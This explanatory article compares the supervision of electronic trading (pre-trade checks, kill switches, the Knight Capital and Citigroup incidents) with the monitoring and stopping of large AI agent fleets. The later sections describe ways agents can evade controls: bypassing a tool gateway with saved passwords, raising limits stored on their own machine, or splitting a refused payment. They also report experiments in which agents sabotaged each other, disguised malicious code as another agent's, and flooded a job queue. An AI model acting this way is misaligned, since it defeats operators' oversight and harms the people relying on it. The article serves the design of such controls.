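# What securities market surveillance teaches about monitoring fleets of fast autonomous agents

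## How electronic markets are supervised, and what an agent fleet is

Market surveillance is the monitoring of trading on stock, options and futures exchanges for fraud, manipulation and malfunction. It is part of a wider system of supervision that also includes limits on what a trader may send to an exchange, automatic stops, record-keeping duties and fines. Computer programs now send most of the orders in these markets, faster than any person can follow, and exchanges, brokers and regulators have had decades to learn how to supervise this trading. Developers of artificial intelligence have recently begun to run thousands of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions through software tools. Several writers have therefore asked which of the markets' methods would work on agents.

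### The path of an order

A small investment firm might use a program to trade shares. When a price changes on the exchange, the program sends an order to buy 200 shares of one company at no more than $50.00 each. Firms often run such programs on servers they rent in the exchange's data centre, because a shorter cable saves time. Ordinary software needs several microseconds (millionths of a second) to read the new price and write the order. Firms that compete on speed build the logic into dedicated chips, which can do this in less than one microsecond.

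Only an exchange's members may send it orders, so other firms trade through a broker that is a member. The broker's system automatically checks each order against limits on its size, its price and the amount the client may still spend, and the order must pass before it reaches the exchange. This pre-order check, which the industry calls a "pre-trade control", takes around a microsecond on specialised hardware and perhaps tens of microseconds in ordinary software.

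The exchange timestamps the order and passes it to the matching engine, the program that maintains the order book, which is a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time. If somebody already has 200 shares on offer at $50.00 or less, the two orders trade. If nobody does, the new order waits behind any earlier bids at the same price. The exchange then confirms the result to the broker and publishes the change on its data feed, typically within tens or hundreds of microseconds of receiving the order. Other programs read the feed and respond. In the United States, the money and the shares normally change hands on the next business day.

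Distance can add more delay than computing does. The big American stock exchanges have their machines in several buildings in New Jersey, and an order takes roughly a hundred microseconds or more to travel from one building to another. A signal from the futures market near Chicago takes about four milliseconds to reach them. Both delays are much shorter than a blink, and nobody approves individual orders. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay on what trading failures can teach about AI agents, the newsletter writer meelod points out that people in fast markets exercise control before and around the trade, by setting limits, approving strategies, responding to warnings and changing the system after a failure.

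### Who supervises

The trading firm tests its own programs, sets their limits and employs people to watch them. Only the firm knows what a program was meant to do. The broker sees all the orders a client sends through it, but not those sent through other brokers. US rules make the broker responsible for checking the orders it handles before they reach the market. An exchange sees every order on its own book, whoever sent it, but not the orders on other exchanges' books.

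A trader can exploit that last gap by placing misleading orders on one exchange and profiting on another. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does most of the surveillance across exchanges. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government oversight. Its president, Cook, writes in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that it has more than 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 registered people. Exchanges have self-regulatory duties too, and FINRA has contracts to carry out cross-market surveillance for 26 self-regulatory organisations that operate 35 stock and options exchanges. Its algorithms, some of which have used AI for years, go through hundreds of billions of market events a day. FINRA's staff investigate what looks suspicious, or refer it to a government agency if it falls outside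 their jurisdiction.

Those referrals usually go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission does the same for futures, where the exchanges carry out much of the daily surveillance themselves. Both commissions write rules and oversee the self-regulatory bodies. They can also demand documents and testimony, and take offenders to court. The Department of Justice brings the criminal cases.

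### Control and surveillance

These layers carry out control and surveillance. Control blocks an action before it happens or stops a series of similar actions already under way. Surveillance examines actions afterwards.

A pre-order check must finish in microseconds, so it can do little more than compare numbers from a single order and a few stored totals. An analyst at FINRA can spend weeks examining the same order alongside everything the trader did before and after it, on every exchange. By then the trade has happened and somebody may have lost money on it, so surveillance protects the market mainly by making potential offenders expect a penalty.

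Mistakes by controls also affect traders more directly than mistakes by surveillance systems. A control that wrongly stops a legitimate order does so immediately, and the trader may miss the price. A surveillance system's mistake is a false alert (a notice that some activity matches a suspicious pattern), which takes an analyst's time but normally doesn't affect the trader.

The main mechanisms, in order of how soon they act, are these:

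| How soon | Mechanism | What sets it off | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | Pre-order check | An order outside a limit on size, price or credit | Broker, often also the trading firm and the exchange |
| Seconds | Kill switch: cancels one firm's or algorithm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | A person's decision, or a total that passes a limit | Trading firm, broker or exchange |
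| Seconds | Trading pause: an automatic, short stop in one stock or contract | A price at the edge of its permitted band | Exchanges |
| Minutes | Market-wide halt: a stop in all stocks at once (also called a circuit breaker) | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 share index | All stock exchanges together |
| The next day | Audit trail, the time-stamped record of every order from its creation to its execution or cancellation, and the alerts that come from searching it | A suspicious pattern in the record | Exchanges, FINRA |
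| Years | Penalties | Proof or a settlement that someone broke a rule | Exchanges, FINRA, government regulators, courts |

The left-hand column shows how long each mechanism takes to act, but the effect may last much longer. A pause in a single US stock lasts five minutes, according to the trade publication IT Brew. A fall of 7% or 13% in the index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. American exchanges adopted the current versions of both mechanisms after the flash crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

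The automatic mechanisms that act within minutes all compare a number with a limit. This works for malfunctioning programs, which tend to produce too many orders or orders at absurd prices. Manipulation is harder to detect this way. A spoofer, for example, misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Each order may be quite ordinary in size and price, so an investigator needs the record of what the trader did next and has to judge why they did it.

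### Agent fleets

An agent fleet is a large number of AI agents, often copies of one model, that run at the same time and act through software tools with little human review of each action. The operator is the company or person who runs an agent or a trading algorithm and is responsible for it.

The largest fleet that a laboratory has described in 2026 worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts how a group of around 10,000 concurrent agents showed that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group, and they reached the answer about 88 hours after the first of them started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages, or eight or nine a second, and no person could have read them as they came. If the 10,000 agents sent all of them,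 each agent sent one about every twenty minutes. OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems and used another AI tool to gather the best ideas from each group and feed them back.

Anthropic's example is smaller, and its developers have described its supervision in more detail. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access, and could reach the shared database and code only through a gateway. The equivalent of a market control was a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), which checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. The equivalent of market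 surveillance was a separate monitor that reviewed each action offline.

Fleets have also been used in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes agents searching DNA data with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents at around 950.

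The two mathematical fleets worked in isolation, so their mistakes could hardly affect anyone outside. Businesses also want agents that can send email, make payments or change live software, and these agents affect third parties, much as trading programs do.

### The comparison with markets

In 2025 IT Brew discussed the flash crash alongside the spread of AI agents in business. It quoted Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive formerly in corporate finance, who imagined retailers whose agents all follow a rule to order twelve months of stock from the cheapest vendor in China, just as news of tariffs arrives. Demand and prices would surge, and a marketplace of vendors has no circuit breaker.

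Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, treats agents as the third generation of financial automation, after fixed trading rules and then machine learning that made predictions. In Gong's account, earlier programs automated one task, while an agent can gather information, choose an action and carry it out. Gong argues that the danger to a market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how similar they are, how directly their decisions turn into trades, how much infrastructure they share, and how much of their behaviour supervisors can see. The argument is about agents in finance, but none of these factors is unique to finance.

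meelod's essay applies the comparison to agents in general and gives the best objection to it, which is that markets are unusually measurable. Prices update continuously, systems log the trades, and failures show up in dollars. A biased hiring screen or a misleading medical summary does harm slowly, and "there may be no obvious 'price band' to trip." meelod accepts the objection and concludes that finance can offer AI governance a discipline of questions but no master template.

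Four questions are enough to sort the mechanisms. They are the transfer questions:

1. Does every action pass a point where someone can check it?
2. Does some number signal harm quickly?
3. Can a supervisor trace each action to an operator?
4. Is stopping cheap and safe?

Several features of electronic markets make trading algorithms easier to supervise. A program can do little except send, change or cancel an order, and each message has a handful of fixed fields, such as the stock, side, quantity and price. Messages reach the exchange through a small number of gateways, which belong to brokers and exchanges that already have legal duties. Supervisors can use prices, positions and order counts to spot trouble as it happens, though these reveal little about intent. Each order carries an identifier that can be traced to a firm, and the broker knows whose account it came from. Stopping an algorithm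 usually does little harm because orders that have not traded can be cancelled. But if a firm has bought in one market and not yet sold in another, stopping it leaves it with a position it did not mean to hold and may cause a loss.

AI agents differ on each point. A single shell command can delete a database or send a file abroad, so a checker has to work out what the command would do before it can apply any limit. A cap on a trader's position has one clear meaning, but meelod notes that the equivalent for an agent could be a cap on spending, external messages, access to sensitive data or something else. The Fermat agents had to go through a gateway because their developers had built one, but an agent in an ordinary company may act through a browser, an email account and a dozen outside services with no common checkpoint.

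Tracing an action to an agent is also less certain. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged each other's work, and in some runs they deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. Although the researchers set up the conflict, the experiment shows that an action may be logged under the wrong agent's name.

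Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of the code. This did no harm, but copies would tend to share a bad decision in the same way, and a limit on each agent separately might miss it.

Stopping an agent can leave work half done. According to meelod, whoever stops it has to know where it is running, which credentials it holds, what it has already changed and which other systems depend on those changes. The agent may also change from one day to the next. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes effort.

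Speed is the one difference that might make a supervisor's job easier. A language model usually needs seconds to produce its next action, so a check that would be too slow for an exchange may hardly delay an agent. But agents can also write programs that run at ordinary machine speed. In an Anthropic experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

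## Checks that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange

Until 2011 an American broker could let a customer trade on an exchange without checking the customer's orders first. Each exchange member puts an identifier on its orders, and some brokers lent theirs to fast trading firms, whose orders then bypassed the brokers' systems. The industry called this "naked" access. It saved a little time, but the broker might not know what trading was happening under its name and could not stop it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, reports that some brokers relied only on the customer's assurance that suitable controls existed.

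### The American rule

The rule covers every broker with access to a stock exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders much as an exchange does. It applies to the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. The broker must have automatic checks that block an order if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or similarity to earlier orders suggests a mistake. The checks must also enforce any legal condition that applies when the order is entered, such as a halt in the stock, and stop customers from trading securities that are off limits to them. Because these checks must happen before the order reaches the market, the rule has effectively prohibited naked access, as FINRA's *Market Access* notes.

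The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, and its capital is at risk if a customer can't pay. The customer may well prefer looser checks, especially if it competes on speed. The rule makes an exception when the customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to run a particular check, for instance because it knows the ultimate client.

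Some firms and exchanges that commented on the proposal wanted exchanges to do the checking, because an exchange would treat all its orders alike. The SEC allowed brokers to use an exchange's tools but kept them responsible for the checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems its examiners have since found, including brokers that let an exchange set their financial limits without their input and brokers that didn't understand how a supplier's controls worked.

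The SEC requires controls to be "reasonably designed" for the business but sets no numerical limits, so a broker with retail clients may use different limits from one that serves high-frequency traders. This flexibility also means a broker can nominally comply with limits too high to stop anything, and FINRA has found unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits. The main safeguard is that the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

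### The European rules

The EU regulates algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets out the details. The American rule requires brokers to check orders, while RTS 6 requires this of any investment firm that trades by algorithm and any broker that gives clients direct access to a market. The broker's checks must be separate from any the client runs, and only the broker may change their limits.

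RTS 6 is also more specific. It requires price limits, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and a maximum number of messages. It also requires an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after it has run a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Before a firm deploys a new algorithm, it must limit the number of securities and markets the algorithm may trade in, as well as the algorithm's orders and positions. A firm may send an order that its checks have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade alone, after its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. Instead of the chief executive's certificate, RTS 6 requires a yearly validation report, which the risk managers write and senior management approves.

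In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined how firms applied these rules. Most firms had the checks, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that their practices often diverged and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance. It distinguishes a hard block, which a trader cannot override, from a soft block, a warning at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones. It suggests that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order.

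The briefing also covers firms that now use reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. When these firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals the system might produce. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

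British firms have had similar problems. A 2025 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing among algorithmic trading firms, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

### The checks and their costs

The table gives typical checks for a share that last traded at $50. The figures are only illustrations, as each firm sets its own.

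| Check | The system rejects an order if | A legitimate order that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Price | it is a buy above $52.50 or a sell below $47.50 (5% from the last trade) | One that follows real news, when the price has just jumped |
| Size | it is for more than 20,000 shares, or price × quantity exceeds $1 million | A pension fund's large purchase |
| Credit | money already used + waiting buy orders + this order exceeds the client's limit | One from a client whose waiting orders will mostly never trade |
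| Position | shares held + waiting buy orders + this order exceeds 50,000 shares | A purchase that offsets a risk in another market |
| Duplicates | the account has sent five identical orders in the last second | One of several equal slices of a large order |
| Message rate | the account has already sent 500 messages in the last second | A dealer's new prices in a burst of trading |
| Self-match | it would trade with a waiting order from the same owner | One from a separate desk at the same firm |

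The size check is the quickest because it needs only the order and a fixed limit. Most other checks need a stored total or a recent price, and the system must update the total before it handles the next order. This update is quick on one machine, but a broker that runs several must either share one total among them, which requires a network message for each order, or give each machine part of the limit, in which case one may reject an order while another has room left.

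Exchanges commonly offer self-match prevention themselves, because the matching engine already holds the waiting orders. The firm chooses in advance whether the exchange cancels the newer order, the older one or both.

Under RTS 6, cancellations count towards the message limit, along with new and changed orders. But a dealer who cannot cancel an old offer may have to trade at a bad price, so a limit that blocks cancellations can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

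There seem to be no public figures on how many legitimate orders these checks reject. ESMA expects firms to count how often each check is triggered and to use the counts when revising the limits.

Rejecting an order can lead to a loss even when the exchange's check works correctly, as happened at Citigroup in 2018. A client wanted to move a holding of 3,516,027 shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the desk that handled rejections saw only the purchase and did not know it was linked to a sale. The desk split the purchase in two and resubmitted the first 2,000,000 shares just before the close, with no price limit. Nobody had resubmitted the sale, so the purchase pushed the price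 up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### When every order is small enough

A size limit can also work as designed and still let through a harmful number of small orders. In an example from the SEC, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000, so it passes a $1 million size limit. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders, worth $720 million in total.

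Lowering the size limit wouldn't help, because a limit that stopped $6,000 orders would stop most ordinary trading too. A limit of 500 messages a second would only halve the total, to $360 million. The broker needs a cumulative limit, which adds up the orders. Suppose it allows this client $5 million in all. The test for each new order is then:

value already used + value of this order ≤ $5,000,000

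After 833 orders the total is $4,998,000. The next order would bring it to $5,004,000, so the system rejects it and every identical order that follows. This happens less than a second after the fault begins. The client may be left with almost $5 million of shares it didn't want, but it can sell them, probably at a modest loss.

If a firm's system adds an order to its running total only when the exchange confirms a trade, a fast program can send many more orders before the total changes. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to count orders as soon as they send them. A limit on the net position, which is purchases minus sales, can also miss a fault. A program that keeps buying 300 shares at $20.02 and selling them at $19.98 loses $12 each time but never holds more than 300 shares. At 500 rounds a second, it would lose $720,000 in two minutes. A limit on the total value traded, purchases plus sales,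 would stop it.

Firms send many large "parent" orders to the exchange as a series of smaller "child" orders. ESMA expects firms to check the parent, each child and the running total of the children, in case the program that splits the order gets stuck in a loop. The American broker Knight Capital had this kind of failure in 2012.

### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the basket's value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader didn't notice because the one total they checked read −58,000,000, which looked right. A data feed was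 down, and the system had used −1 in place of the index price to calculate that total.

A window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. These limited the order for each company's shares to $2 billion and 200 million shares, and they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders were worth $196 billion in total but averaged only about $670 million each, so they passed. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without scrolling. A soft block also applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but the missing data kept it from showing the total. A second window did show about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

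Citigroup's execution system rejected seven more orders because of missing data and closed markets. It began selling the remaining $189 billion in small portions scheduled to last all day. Further controls suspended 242 of the orders as they ran. One of these controls, which caught only eight orders, stopped trading in a share whose price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

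The trader saw a strange figure in a risk report at 09:07 and cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after entering it. Two teams should have noticed earlier. One had 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. The other used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and it sent an email about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The blocks, the suspensions and the slow schedule had kept more than 99% of the basket off the market, but within five minutes of the first sales an index of European shares was down just over 4% from its previous close. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall.

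A hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London desk got one eleven days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion. That is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so other checks would still have to catch a smaller typing error. Citigroup also cut the hard limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million.

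Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA and Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one but never followed an order through all of them. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

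### Limits on AI agents

For AI agents, the nearest thing to a broker's check is a tool gateway, a program that receives each request to use a tool and decides whether to pass it on. The first transfer question was whether every action passes a point where someone can check it. With a gateway, the answer is yes only if the agent has no other route. An agent with a browser and a saved password can bypass the gateway, much as customers with naked access bypassed the broker. The operator can prevent this by keeping the passwords in the gateway, where the agent cannot read them. The principle of exclusive control also transfers well. An agent that can edit files on its own machine may be able to raise its own limits if they are stored there, so the limits should be kept on a system the agent cannot change.

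Permissions are the simplest limits to transfer. Under RTS 6, a firm must block orders from a trader who has no permission to trade that security. A gateway can likewise restrict an agent to a list of permitted tools, folders and email recipients. Brokers already set similar limits on customers' AI agents. Robinhood confines an agent's trades to a separate account that holds only the money the user puts there, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The user is responsible for those trades. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that other brokers have also set up separate accounts or barred AI plug-ins from customers' wallets.

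Spending and message limits also work on agents, and the second transfer question, whether harm quickly shows up in some number, is easy to answer for both. An ordinary message limit would probably have stopped the flood of job-queue requests in Anthropic's experiment. The difference between per-order and cumulative limits matters even more in a fleet. If 1,000 agents may each spend $200 a day, together they can spend $200,000 a day, so the operator needs a running total for the whole fleet. An agent that starts helper agents is like a parent order with child orders, and the operator can deduct each helper's budget from the parent's. Keeping a shared total adds a delay that is a burden in a market but hardly matters for language models, which act more slowly.

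Money is easy to limit because amounts add up and a gateway can check them regardless of what the payments are for. Code is harder to limit because a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a customer database, and the same command may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a live one. The gateway also cannot add up the risks of separate commands. One script might collect passwords and another might upload a file, and only the two together would be theft.

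Whether a message is harmful depends on facts outside its text. An email asking an accounts clerk to change a supplier's bank details may have the same wording whether the supplier has really moved banks or the request is fraudulent. Persuasion is even harder to limit, because its effects appear in what people later believe and do, and there is no agreed unit for measuring them.

A gateway can still measure some things about an action, such as the number of people who will receive an email, the files a command changes or the amount of data that leaves the company. Limits on these quantities reduce how far a bad action can spread, but they don't identify it as bad. The operator needs a person or a classifier to do that, like the classifier that checked the commands of Anthropic's Fermat agents. A classifier only estimates whether an action is harmful, so at any threshold it will probably pass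 some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. Asking a person to approve each action amounts to a soft block, and the Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of those with one click. A hard block would be safer for any action that could do very serious damage.

The third transfer question, whether a supervisor can trace each action to an operator, matters here because a cumulative limit requires adding each action to the right operator's total. RTS 6 requires brokers to give each client with direct access a unique code. If an online service can't tell that ten accounts belong to the same operator, that operator has ten separate limits.

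The fourth question is whether stopping is easy and safe. Refusing one action usually is, but an agent may respond to a refusal in ways that a simple trading program would not. If the gateway refuses a payment of $800 and gives the reason, the agent may try two payments of $400. ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from splitting a blocked order in this way, and a gateway could do the same by adding up the payments to each recipient. A refusal halfway through a task can also leave the work unfinished, as when an agent has booked flights and then has no money left for the hotel. The operator can prevent some of these cases by having the gateway reserve the whole budget before the agent starts.

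## Kill switches for a single firm or algorithm

Kill switches exist for situations like the one at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when the American broker sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

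### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fullest account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

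In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

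At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The trades averaged around 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders wouldn't have stopped them. Knight had a limit on prices, but it didn't cover these orders because they arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

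Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old code, so further customer orders set off Power Peg there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

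### What would have stopped it

The cheapest remedy was to have a second technician check the servers, who could have found the missed one before 1 August. Anyone who read the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before trading began.

Once the market was open, the quickest control would have been to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check could have stopped the router as soon as the child orders for any customer exceeded what that customer had asked for, probably within the first seconds. The SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison.

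A limit on the firm's total position would have worked almost as quickly. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into a holding account, which had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account must have passed its limit almost immediately. But the limit wasn't linked to the router. Staff watched positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

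Two million dollars may have been too low for an automatic stop, because the positions left over on a normal morning could have exceeded it. If Knight had instead set a firm-wide limit of $100 million, the router would have reached it in about 40 seconds at its average rate. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost around $7 million. The limit would have to add the value of the shares bought to the value of the shares sold short, because the difference between them was only about $350 million even at the end of the 45 minutes.

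Knight already used automatic stops elsewhere. One trading group's strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit. Another desk had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it quoted prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting after a trade, but didn't consider whether its other systems needed better controls.

### How a kill switch works

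To stop a trading program completely, a kill switch blocks new orders, cancels the ones waiting on the exchange, and may then cut the program's connection. If the switch cancels first, a faulty program may replace the cancelled orders at once. If it cuts the connection first, the old orders may stay on the exchange's book with nobody able to withdraw them. Even in the right sequence, some orders will trade before the cancellation arrives.

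In the EU, RTS 6 requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only stop everything. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in direct contact at all times with somebody who does.

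Brokers and exchanges have switches too. A broker can stop a client whose own controls have failed, but only for orders that pass through that broker. An exchange can stop a firm even if the firm's systems have crashed, but only on its own book. A companion regulation requires EU exchanges to have this power. They can use it when a member asks for help because it cannot cancel its own orders, when the book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Knight was trading on several venues, so a single exchange's switch would have stopped only part of the flow, and the firm itself was in the best position to stop all of it.

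An automatic switch typically has limits on the day's loss, the value of open positions and the number of messages or trades in a short period. Firms commonly set a warning some way below each limit so that staff can act first. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts to appear within five seconds of the event that causes them, but it doesn't require a person to respond within any particular time. Knight took on about $12 million of positions in five seconds, which it could easily have survived, but the problem continued for 45 minutes, and the damage came from the positions it took on in the rest of that time.

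Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which takes effect without a human decision. The firm's system and the exchange send each other short messages at regular intervals to show that the connection is alive. If the firm's messages stop, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders. This protects a firm whose server has crashed and can no longer update its prices. However, a brief network fault can also trigger the cancellation of every waiting order, and resubmitted orders go to the back of the queue. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have helped Knight, whose faulty server stayed connected throughout.

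To decide whether to stop a program, staff need to know what it has done, but the fault may also affect the program's own records. Exchanges therefore offer a drop copy, a second feed of the firm's orders and trades, sent to a separate system such as that of its risk managers or broker. If the program has recorded 10,000 shares bought and the drop copy lists 400,000, staff can see that something is wrong without understanding the program. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the outside records arrive in real time. A firm that trades on ten exchanges has to combine ten feeds to know its total position. The comparison also has to lead to an alert or a stop, which Knight's monitoring screen did not.

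### What a stop leaves behind

A kill switch can cancel orders but not trades. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still held the positions that led to its $460 million loss.

A needless stop can also create a risky position. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and intends to sell index futures worth the same amount, so that a fall in the market would cost it little. If somebody presses the switch between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without that protection, and a 1% fall costs it $500,000. The switch may block the order that would reduce the risk, so a firm needs another way to trade after a stop and people who know how to use it. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and to have arrangements for managing the orders and positions that remain.

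Stopping trading also has more ordinary costs. A client that has bought only 40,000 of the 100,000 shares it wanted may have to wait for the rest while the price rises. A dealer that has withdrawn its prices earns nothing until it returns. Stopping Knight's router would have interrupted a system that normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

These costs make people reluctant to press the switch before they are sure, but waiting for certainty is usually a mistake. Suppose staff think the probability that a program is faulty is p. Stopping it now saves an amount L if it is faulty and costs an amount C if it isn't. They should stop it when

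p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute while trading. If finding the cause would take ten minutes, the loss from letting a faulty system run until then, L, is about $100 million. If a needless stop would cost $1 million, staff should press the switch once they think there is a 1% chance of a fault.

The person at the switch may hesitate to use it. Stopping a healthy program has an immediate cost that everybody can trace to them, while nobody can say for certain how much they saved by stopping a faulty one early. A firm can help by agreeing in advance on the threshold for stopping a program, and by building a switch that can stop one algorithm and leave the rest running. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

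### OpenAI's central stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a kill switch for its own research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The mechanism resembles a broker's check. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up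 to 35 seconds because the software saves time by consulting a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

A delay of 35 seconds would be long for a market. Knight made about 52,000 trades in that time and took on about $86 million of positions. A single agent that needs five seconds for each action would take only seven actions in 35 seconds, but a fleet of 10,000 would take 70,000, so the delay matters more as fleets grow.

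If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all jobs that depend on it until the service returns. This resembles cancel-on-disconnect and has the same drawback: a fault in the safety system stops work that is otherwise fine. That is probably a good trade for research, but a hospital or payment company might not accept it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members questioned whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions in finance.

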